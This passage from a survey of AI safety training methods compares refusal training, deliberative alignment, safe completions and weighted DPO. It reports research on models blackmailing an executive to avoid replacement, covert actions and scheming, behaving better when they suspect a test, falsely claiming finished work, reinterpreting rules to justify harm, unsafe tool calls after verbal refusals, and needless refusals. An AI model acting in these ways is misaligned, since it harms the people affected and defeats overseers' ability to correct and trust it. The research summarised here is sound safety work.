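Tests that switch off a model's reasoning are narrower than the comparison in TARS, because the model's parameters still carry the effects of reasoning training, including any improvement in how it reads the prompt. If a model performs equally well with reasoning on and off, some of its safety may still come from training with reasoning.

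### The same safety training on different models

Ri and colleagues also applied several kinds of reasoning-based safety training to the same four models. The table shows results for two of these methods, RAPO and STAIR. RAPO trains on preferences between chains of thought, favouring those whose depth suits the risk of the request. STAIR combines structured safety reasoning with repeated rounds of preference training.

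| Training | Qwen3-8B, harmful answers | Qwen3-8B, needless refusals | gpt-oss-20b, harmful answers | gpt-oss-20b, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

On Qwen3-8B, every method made the model much safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless prompts. STAR-1 had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20b, nearly tripling its rate of harmful answers. STAR-1's examples contain R1's reasoning, and training on them may have displaced what gpt-oss-20b had learned from OpenAI's training.

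Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning-based safety training mostly moves a model along the trade-off between safety and refusal without improving the trade-off itself. Most of the changes from the starting models fit this description, but some methods are better than others. RAPO beat STAR-1 on both measures on Qwen3-8B, but it made gpt-oss-20b worse on both. The results of reasoning-based training on one model therefore do not reliably predict its effects on another.

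The tests did not include TARS. Its advantage in over-refusal was measured on XSTest, which is easier than these harmless prompts, so that advantage might be smaller on a harder test.

### Limits the experiments share

The main results come from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, and TARS used one with 1.5 billion. A small model can make reasoning mistakes that a larger one would avoid, so these experiments may underestimate how much reasoning helps larger models. They could also overestimate it if larger models recognise most disguised requests without a chain of thought.

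All the experiments rely mainly on automatic judges, and the choice of judge can determine the result. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* counted needless refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases and found that Gemma refused 36.0% of XSTest's safe prompts after ordinary SFT. A safety classifier gave a figure of 0%, because it checks for harmful content and refusals contain none. Results also depend on how unfinished responses are counted. One reasoning model that Latif and colleagues tested gave a final answer to only 63.8% of one set of harmful prompts. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%.

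Results can also vary between runs. When the Macquarie researchers ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma model twice with matching settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, especially when researchers trained each model only once.

Kim and colleagues tested only published attacks, most of them designed for models without reasoning, and only in single-turn conversations. They expect new attacks to target the chain of thought directly. An attacker who knows that a TARS model reasons before answering might find weaknesses that these tests missed.

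None of these experiments compares RLHF based on new human ratings with deliberative alignment on the same base model. They are evidence about the effect of reasoning, but they do not show how much difference human feedback or the text of the rules would make.

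## From refusing requests to how agents behave

Tests such as StrongREJECT and XSTest score what a model writes in reply to a request. An agent also acts by calling tools, which are functions in other software that send emails, change records or move money. A harmful reply does damage only if someone uses it, but a tool call takes effect as soon as the software runs it. Agents also choose their own steps towards a goal, so they can do harm that no user requested.

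### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' refusals in chat carry over to tool use. Five open models received matched versions of harmful requests, in an ordinary chat and with tools available. The tools could wire money, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as leaving a required approval blank.

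The researchers counted only requests that the model had refused in chat, so that a model's general willingness to refuse would not affect the result. If R is the set of those requests,

divergence = (requests in R that led to an unsafe tool call) / (all requests in R)

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
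| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B look equally safe in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R's divergence was low because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, not because it was cautious. Every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from wording, because the prompts with tools named specific tools and the chat prompts did not.

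Gupta and colleagues also measured the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool.

A model can refuse a request and carry it out in the same exchange. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a model that wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried and exported restricted clinical data. All six models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes refused and acted in this way. When the system prompt told the models to check authorisation before calling a tool, this still happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 jailbreak attempts.

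The scoring used the final message each model wrote after its last tool call. A model that fetched patient records and then declined to share them would therefore count as a failure. That classification is reasonable where accessing the records is itself a breach, but the failure is milder than transferring money while saying it refuses to.

Training on text refusals sometimes affects tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), fine-tuning three open models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the data, lowered the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call by 19.6 to 61.5 percentage points. The same training did not transfer cleanly to other models, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. A chat refusal is therefore some evidence about how an agent will act, but developers still need to test the agent's actions.

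### Harm that nobody requested

Unlike the tool tests, the scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* contains no harmful request for the model to refuse. A model manages a fictional company's email and has a harmless goal, such as promoting American interests. It reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals, and that the same executive is having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario to remove better options, for example by making the chief executive unreachable.

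Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80. No model blackmailed the executive when Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. Anthropic had designed the scenario to provoke misconduct, and it knew of no such behaviour in real use when it published these results.

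The models' reasoning included ethical concerns. Grok 3 Beta wrote that using the affair was "risky and unethical", then recommended it because of the threat and the lack of time. Reasoning before acting gives little protection if the model puts its goal ahead of those concerns.

### What chat-based RLHF left out

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, which investigated why Claude 4 models behaved this way. The researchers concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, after also considering whether it had accidentally rewarded the behaviour or whether other training had caused it. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data had been ordinary chat-based RLHF data without tool use, which had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat.

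On this account, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was partly continuing a story. Anthropic also ran a smaller version of its alignment training on a Haiku-class model, and misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had been rewarding misconduct, the rate should have risen.

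A small change to the training data supports the diagnosis. Anthropic added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to its harmlessness training but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved faster on honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. Anthropic calls the effect small but significant.

The diagnosis is about the situations in the training data, and developers can also train agents on preferences. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) applied DPO to agent tasks and found that 84% of the safety gains remained after further training for helpfulness.

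*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a training method from Microsoft Research in which a judge model compares complete runs of the same task. The judge sees every tool call, so it can penalise a dangerous step even if the agent's last message looks harmless. Each task has four runs, and each run earns 1 point for every other run it beats and 0.5 for a tie, for a total between 0 and 3. Training cut the harm score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.18 to 0.09 on AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks. The agents also learned to write a plan and, when useful, a safety check before acting, so the judge's preferences alone may not explain the gain.

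Training conversations may not need to include tools if they test the right qualities. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes adding a small amount of such conversation data to ordinary reinforcement learning. In these conversations, the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure. The resulting model beat a baseline trained with the same compute on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of harmful agent behaviour and of cheating to earn reward. This qualifies Anthropic's diagnosis, because rewarding the model's behaviour in conversation also improved how it acted elsewhere.

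### Correct actions with and without reasons

Anthropic's first remedy was to train on situations similar to the test. It had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing system. It then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical route. This lowered the misalignment rate (the share of honeypot runs in which the model took the unethical action) only from 22% to 15%.

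Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well. Anthropic thinks the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good conduct in these situations. This is a practical limit of RLHF, since a reward model can't reliably correct an agent in situations that the reward model itself judges poorly.

For the next version, Sonnet 4 wrote the transcripts with extra instructions in its system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. Anthropic removed these instructions before training, much as OpenAI removes the specification in deliberative alignment. In both sets of transcripts, the model resisted the temptation, but with the extra instructions it more often explained which values were at stake. Training on the new transcripts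 lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%.

The table gives the average rate over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The advice data are a separate dataset.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct behaviour with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
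| Correct behaviour with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on near-copies of the test can remove the behaviour that developers know how to measure but leave similar behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such near-copies and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore looked for training data that did not resemble the test.

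### Learning from other people's dilemmas

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives an opinion. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without waiting for human approval. Claude explains why the operations teams and the company's leaders should set the limit on automated action, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

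Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled them. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misconduct.

The quality of the answers mattered much more than the format. To make each example, Claude wrote and revised a scenario, then answered it under instructions based on its constitution. Finally, it compared the answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match more closely. When Anthropic skipped the scenario revision, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error. When it skipped the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%.

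This is strong evidence that merely giving advice about ethical problems teaches a model little about its own conduct. The evidence that the reasons caused the effect is weaker, because rewriting could have changed the recommendations and tone as well as the reasons, and the experiment does not separate them.

"Reasoning" also has a narrower meaning here than in deliberative alignment. Anthropic turned off extended thinking, Claude's separate chain of thought, in all these datasets. The reasons were part of the answer a user would see.

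Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence of good character because its training included similar scenarios. The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are stronger evidence, though Anthropic acknowledges that its tests can't rule out harmful actions in other situations.

### Documents that describe good conduct

Anthropic also tried to change what the model expects an AI to be like before it learns from chat examples. It trained base models on generated documents about Claude's constitution, written as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories did not target blackmail, and many described difficult everyday conversations.

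Models learned less from the same information when Anthropic rewrote it as questions and answers. Anthropic's explanation is that models learn facts mainly from documents in pretraining, while chat examples mostly teach them how to use those facts. A model trained on new facts in chat format may instead learn that the assistant makes things up.

To see whether the benefit lasts, Anthropic prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model. One received only general fine-tuning. Anthropic first trained the other three on constitutional documents, then gave one the same general fine-tuning, one examples of harmless behaviour, and one examples of Claude discussing its values. All four then went through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned at the start of this stage stayed better aligned throughout.

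The reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents described. Anthropic does not expect its methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents in which fictional AIs choose the better of two actions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, without safety training. The documents improved the model's answers to closely related multiple-choice questions. But on tests of agents, it did no better on average than a model trained without the documents or one trained on documents about AIs behaving badly.

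These findings are compatible. OpenAI's documents described choices in particular scenarios, while many of Anthropic's discussed the principles of a constitution. Anthropic's later training also reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's trained other skills.

### The cheese experiment

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how training a model on documents about its specification affects what it learns from later examples. The documents explain what the specification requires and why, and the model trains on them between pretraining and fine-tuning.

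They first used deliberately ambiguous examples. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things. Another copy was trained on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. Both copies then learned to express these preferences from identical examples. The first went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had therefore determined how each model generalized from the examples.

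The same uncertainty exists in safety training. An example of refusing to commit blackmail could teach a model to respect privacy, obey a particular instruction or avoid one kind of email. A developer can use documents to tell the model which explanation it intends.

For the safety experiment, Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation. It draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence and explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They then fine-tuned two models on single-turn conversations and tested them as email agents that faced replacement. The table gives average misalignment rates.

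| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the paper's deliberative alignment baseline. It copies only the supervised stage of OpenAI's method and leaves out the reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that documents beat full deliberative alignment. The baseline also improved with more data, and on Qwen3-32B both methods came close to zero when Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set to 80,000 examples. With documents, the models reached comparable results using 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents.

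The test also overlapped in subject with the training. Its format was new to the models, but the specification addressed the same situation, an AI that faces replacement. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said that for this experiment they had applied the method to models that could already follow instructions, although it is normally applied earlier. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* notes that the researchers had not tested the method against reinforcement learning.

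### Rules, more rules and explanations

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided the rules into many subrules. Both additions reduced misalignment and what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For example, a model could treat its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule requires it to prevent.

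| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Mowshowitz had worried that reasoning about rules could help a model follow their wording while defeating their purpose. Policy misuse is a mild form of that failure, and explaining the rules' purpose nearly eliminated it. The experiment does not settle whether explanations work better than detailed rules in general, because subrules also helped and the test covered only one kind of misconduct.

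### A few conflicting examples can undo the lesson

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

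Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew lowered this figure to 13%. In chat, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would probably have missed the change.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples of each clause. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those clauses with general descriptions.

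Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a different Gemma model that answered without a chain of thought, the documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

The world was simple and fictional, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. But real training data often contain incentives that conflict with a developer's principles. For example, a reward for finishing a task may favour cutting corners. The experiments suggest developers should check for such conflicts instead of relying on earlier documents to outweigh them.

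### Deliberative alignment against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to train agents to be honest. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. The specification for this training forbids covert actions and strategic deception. It also requires the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert a person when it can't follow the rules.

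The training used a narrow set of environments in which a model had a reason to break rules secretly. The tests covered more than 180 environments in 26 evaluations, including tests for sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Other researchers built these tests independently, using different methods, to make them unlike the training environments.

| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
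|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Responses whose reasoning mentions being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

This is a large improvement in conduct, but given the second row, some of it could come from the models recognising more of the tests. When the researchers edited o3's chain of thought to remove the idea that it was being evaluated, covert actions became more common, while adding the idea made them less common.

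Suppose every response that mentioned an evaluation after training would otherwise have included a covert action. If the two measures cover similar samples, this would explain at most 4.5 points of o3's 12.6-point drop in covert actions, and 5.5 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point drop. A model may also recognise a test without writing so, which this rough limit can't account for.

A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can correlate strongly with its behaviour. When Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider whether its blackmail scenario was a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was a test.

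Other kinds of training also make models more aware that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that explicit mentions of evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI run that trained only capabilities. Tests of this kind may therefore become harder to interpret whatever safety method a developer uses.

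Anti-scheming training lowered deception from 31.4% to 14.2% in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use. OpenAI measured this differently, so the size of the drop is not directly comparable with the results on covert actions. Much everyday deception remained, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

The researchers also tested whether the training could overcome a bad goal the model already had. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training, which mostly suppressed the goal. Further probing found cases where the model still pursued it. The researchers had not trained the model to resist correction, and doing so might have made the goal harder to suppress.

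In rare but serious failures, models acted covertly without considering the specification, or considered it and acted covertly anyway. In a few cases they invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. Later training on skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. Apollo Research concluded that the method in its current form would not be enough for future models.

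### Learning reasons and reasoning before acting

A developer can put reasons in the training data, which affect what the model learns from each example, or let the model reason before it acts, so that it can apply what it has learned to the case at hand. Deliberative alignment does both, so a good result does not show which one the model needed.

Anthropic's advice dataset shows that explanations can improve conduct without training on a separate chain of thought. Li and colleagues similarly found that, on both Qwen models, training on documents and then fine-tuning without chains of thought led to less misalignment than fine-tuning with chains of thought but no documents.

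Agarwal and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they instead gave the models instructions to plan, an optional safety check and a tool for refusing a task. Both models went from refusing none of AgentHarm's malicious tasks to refusing over 90%, and GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. But GPT-4o also refused 19% of the benign tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%, up from none. The refusal tool may explain part of the change, since it gave the models a simple way to stop.

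*STAR-S* (2026) combined the two in a model that learned to reason about safety rules from single-turn chats. The model also became safer on Agent-SafetyBench, a test of tool use, even though its training included no agent tasks. Reasoning learned in chat can therefore make an agent safer, which OpenAI's approach depends on.

Anthropic's honeypot tests leave open whether the version of Claude trained on advice would behave as well if it had to act immediately. The original blackmail scenario asks every model to deliberate before acting. Claude had trained with extended thinking off, but in a published response it still reasoned in writing. It considered five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of ethical principles, and accepted being replaced.

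## Combining preference rewards with safety reasoning

Many of the methods that improved agents' conduct worked in stages, with examples or documents first and rewards later. Developers train production chat models in a similar way. One model can have both a preference reward and reasoning training, because the reward scores what the model writes and reasoning training changes how it arrives at it. Developers can apply the two in sequence or combine them in a single reward or a preference loss. In every case, they have to decide whether to base the reward on the chain of thought as well as the answer.

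### DeepSeek-R1: reasoning first, preferences last

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline for a large reasoning model. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and trained it in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic problems whose answers a program can check, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
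3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning tasks and the rest tasks such as writing and translation.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which adds general requests and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The researchers trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average winner. The reward model evaluates only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

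The safety model evaluates the whole output, including the chain of thought, because harmful material can appear in either the reasoning or the final answer. It was trained on single responses labelled safe or unsafe rather than on comparisons. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its response receives only that set's score, much like the split reward in TARS. A stock refusal can therefore receive the maximum score on a safety prompt.

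The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek built up reasoning skills with program-checked rewards before it introduced preference rewards, because new reasoning skills are fragile. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people want. Guo and colleagues show that the helpfulness score rose during training while performance on competitive programming problems fell.

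The final stage greatly improved R1's results on tests of general helpfulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. Its score on a mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

The safety results were much weaker. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, then combined them with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o judged the responses.

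| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| OpenAI o1, including any filters | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

V3 and R1 share a pretrained model, but R1 gave far more unsafe answers to jailbreaks. Most of their later training also differs, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, the result shows that a model can have long chains of thought and a safety reward and resist attacks poorly. Deliberative alignment centres on teaching a model the text of safety rules and how to apply them, and DeepSeek's method has no step that does either. Most of the protection in DeepSeek's own service comes from a filter that flags risky conversations with a keyword search and then uses DeepSeek-V3 to check them against written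 standards.

Including the reasoning in what the reward scores also did not keep unsafe content out of it. On HarmBench, R1 without the filter scored 58% for safety when the judge saw only the answer and 35% when it also saw the chain of thought. Many of the failures involved copyright, such as writing out song lyrics.

### Safe completions: one reward for safety and helpfulness

OpenAI trained o3 to choose between complying and refusing. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues kept the two stages of deliberative alignment but changed what the model learns in each. When the model writes its fine-tuning examples, it chooses among a full answer, a partial answer limited to general information, and a refusal with a reason and suggested alternatives.

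In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each final answer, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a serious or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly with useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal. Neither score takes the chain of thought into account.

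OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The test is now whether an answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for something illegal. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a detailed guide. If the user states a harmful intent, the model should refuse to give even information that would otherwise be allowed.

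Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. The user could be a worried owner or a thief. The table applies the formula to invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview with advice on protection | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
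| Overview that also names particular equipment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The flat refusal gets a low reward, so the model cannot do well by refusing everything. The instructions get no reward, however useful they are. Adding the two scores instead would give the instructions 1.0, almost as much as the flat refusal's 1.1.

The fourth row shows a weakness of multiplying the two scores. The answer breaks the policy mildly, but its extra helpfulness more than makes up for the lower safety score. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, yet the formula lets helpfulness offset some loss of safety whenever s is above zero. How much it can offset depends on how quickly the safety model lowers s as an answer becomes more detailed.

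### What safe completions changed

OpenAI compared the method with refusal training on two models similar to o4-mini. The models had the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training, and differed only in the kind they received. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. A reasoning model graded every response for safety and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

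Safe completions made the model safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. That last gain partly reflects the scale, which scores a flat refusal as 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives as high as 3, so the score can rise without the model giving malicious users what they wanted.

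Human reviewers provided a better check, judging responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table also includes OpenAI's comparison of o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, although the two models differ in much more than safety training.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
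| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, safe completions also cut the share of clearly unsafe responses by a third. The experiment is good evidence for the approach as a whole, but it changed both the fine-tuning examples and the reward, so it does not show how much the formula contributed.

The remaining mistakes were also milder. OpenAI tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks and graded how harmful the unsafe responses were. Of o3's unsafe responses, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The rate of unsafe responses alone would not show this improvement, because it counts a vague hint and a working protocol equally.

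Safe completions reduce flat refusals, but they can also turn a full answer into a partial one. o3 fully answered an innocently worded pyrotechnics request. GPT-5 withheld the current, battery and wiring details, pointed to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without values. A licensed technician would probably have preferred o3's answer.

Safe completions do not depend on a long chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that every GPT-5 model uses them, including the fast version that handles most questions. OpenAI credits them with the fast version's significant improvement over GPT-4o on illicit requests, although the fast version did significantly worse in two other categories.

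### Alignment-weighted DPO: finding the part at fault

Hu and colleagues developed their version of DPO, with separate losses for the reasoning and the answer, after examining successful jailbreaks of a model they had fine-tuned on safety reasoning. In about 15% of the failures, the model either reasoned correctly and then gave an unsafe answer, or reasoned badly and still gave a safe one.

To build the training data, this fine-tuned model writes several responses to each harmful prompt from WildJailbreak. A judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the response as a whole. The researchers then pair responses whose overall scores differ by more than a set threshold, and the less harmful one becomes the preferred response. The weights on the reasoning loss (w₁) and the answer loss (w₂) depend on where the two responses differ:

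w₁ = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂) and w₂ = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ is the difference in harm between the two chains of thought, and d₂ is the difference in harm between the two answers. The loss for each part is the ordinary DPO loss, calculated only from that part's tokens.

For example, suppose the rejected response scores 2 for harm in its reasoning and 9 for harm in its answer, while the preferred response scores 1 for both. Then d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 8, so the answer gets 89% of the weight. Ordinary DPO adds up the changes in probability over every token, so a long chain of thought can dominate the calculation even when most of the harm is in a short answer.

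The table shows average attack success rates over harmful requests in plain form and under 20 kinds of jailbreak. The second column is for a non-reasoning model with ordinary DPO added.

| Model | SFT, no reasoning | SFT and DPO, no reasoning | SFT with reasoning | SFT with reasoning, weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
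| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

Combining preferences with reasoning gave the lowest attack success rate on every model, but DPO without reasoning did almost as well on the two Llama 3 models. The larger gaps on Llama 2 and Mistral come almost entirely from requests translated into other languages. On those requests, the attack success rates were 26.4% and 13.4% for DPO without reasoning, compared with 4.1% and 1.7% for the combined method. This fits Boaz Barak's argument that a model can use its chain of thought to apply safety rules in languages its safety training did not cover.

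These columns do not isolate the effect of the weights. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B with the same preference data, Hu and colleagues report that the weighted loss beat ordinary DPO on safety and general knowledge. Their claim that ordinary DPO damages general knowledge is weaker because it rests on a drop in Mistral's accuracy from 48.3% to 41.5%. The results list exactly the same post-DPO accuracy and spread for Llama 2 as for Mistral, which looks like a copying error.

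STAIR, another method that combines reasoning with preferences, did better than Weighted DPO in one comparison using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. After three rounds of STAIR, the model had an attack success rate of 1.3% and 71.3% accuracy on general knowledge, compared with 2.9% and 65.3% after a single round of Weighted DPO. Hu and colleagues point out that STAIR's repeated rounds require much more computation.

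The main results do not measure refusals of harmless prompts. The preference pairs come from harmful prompts and favour whichever response is less harmful, so this stage does not directly penalise needless refusals. The model could therefore have become less useful in ways that neither the low attack success rates nor general knowledge questions would reveal.

### SEAR: rewarding harmful thoughts and safe answers

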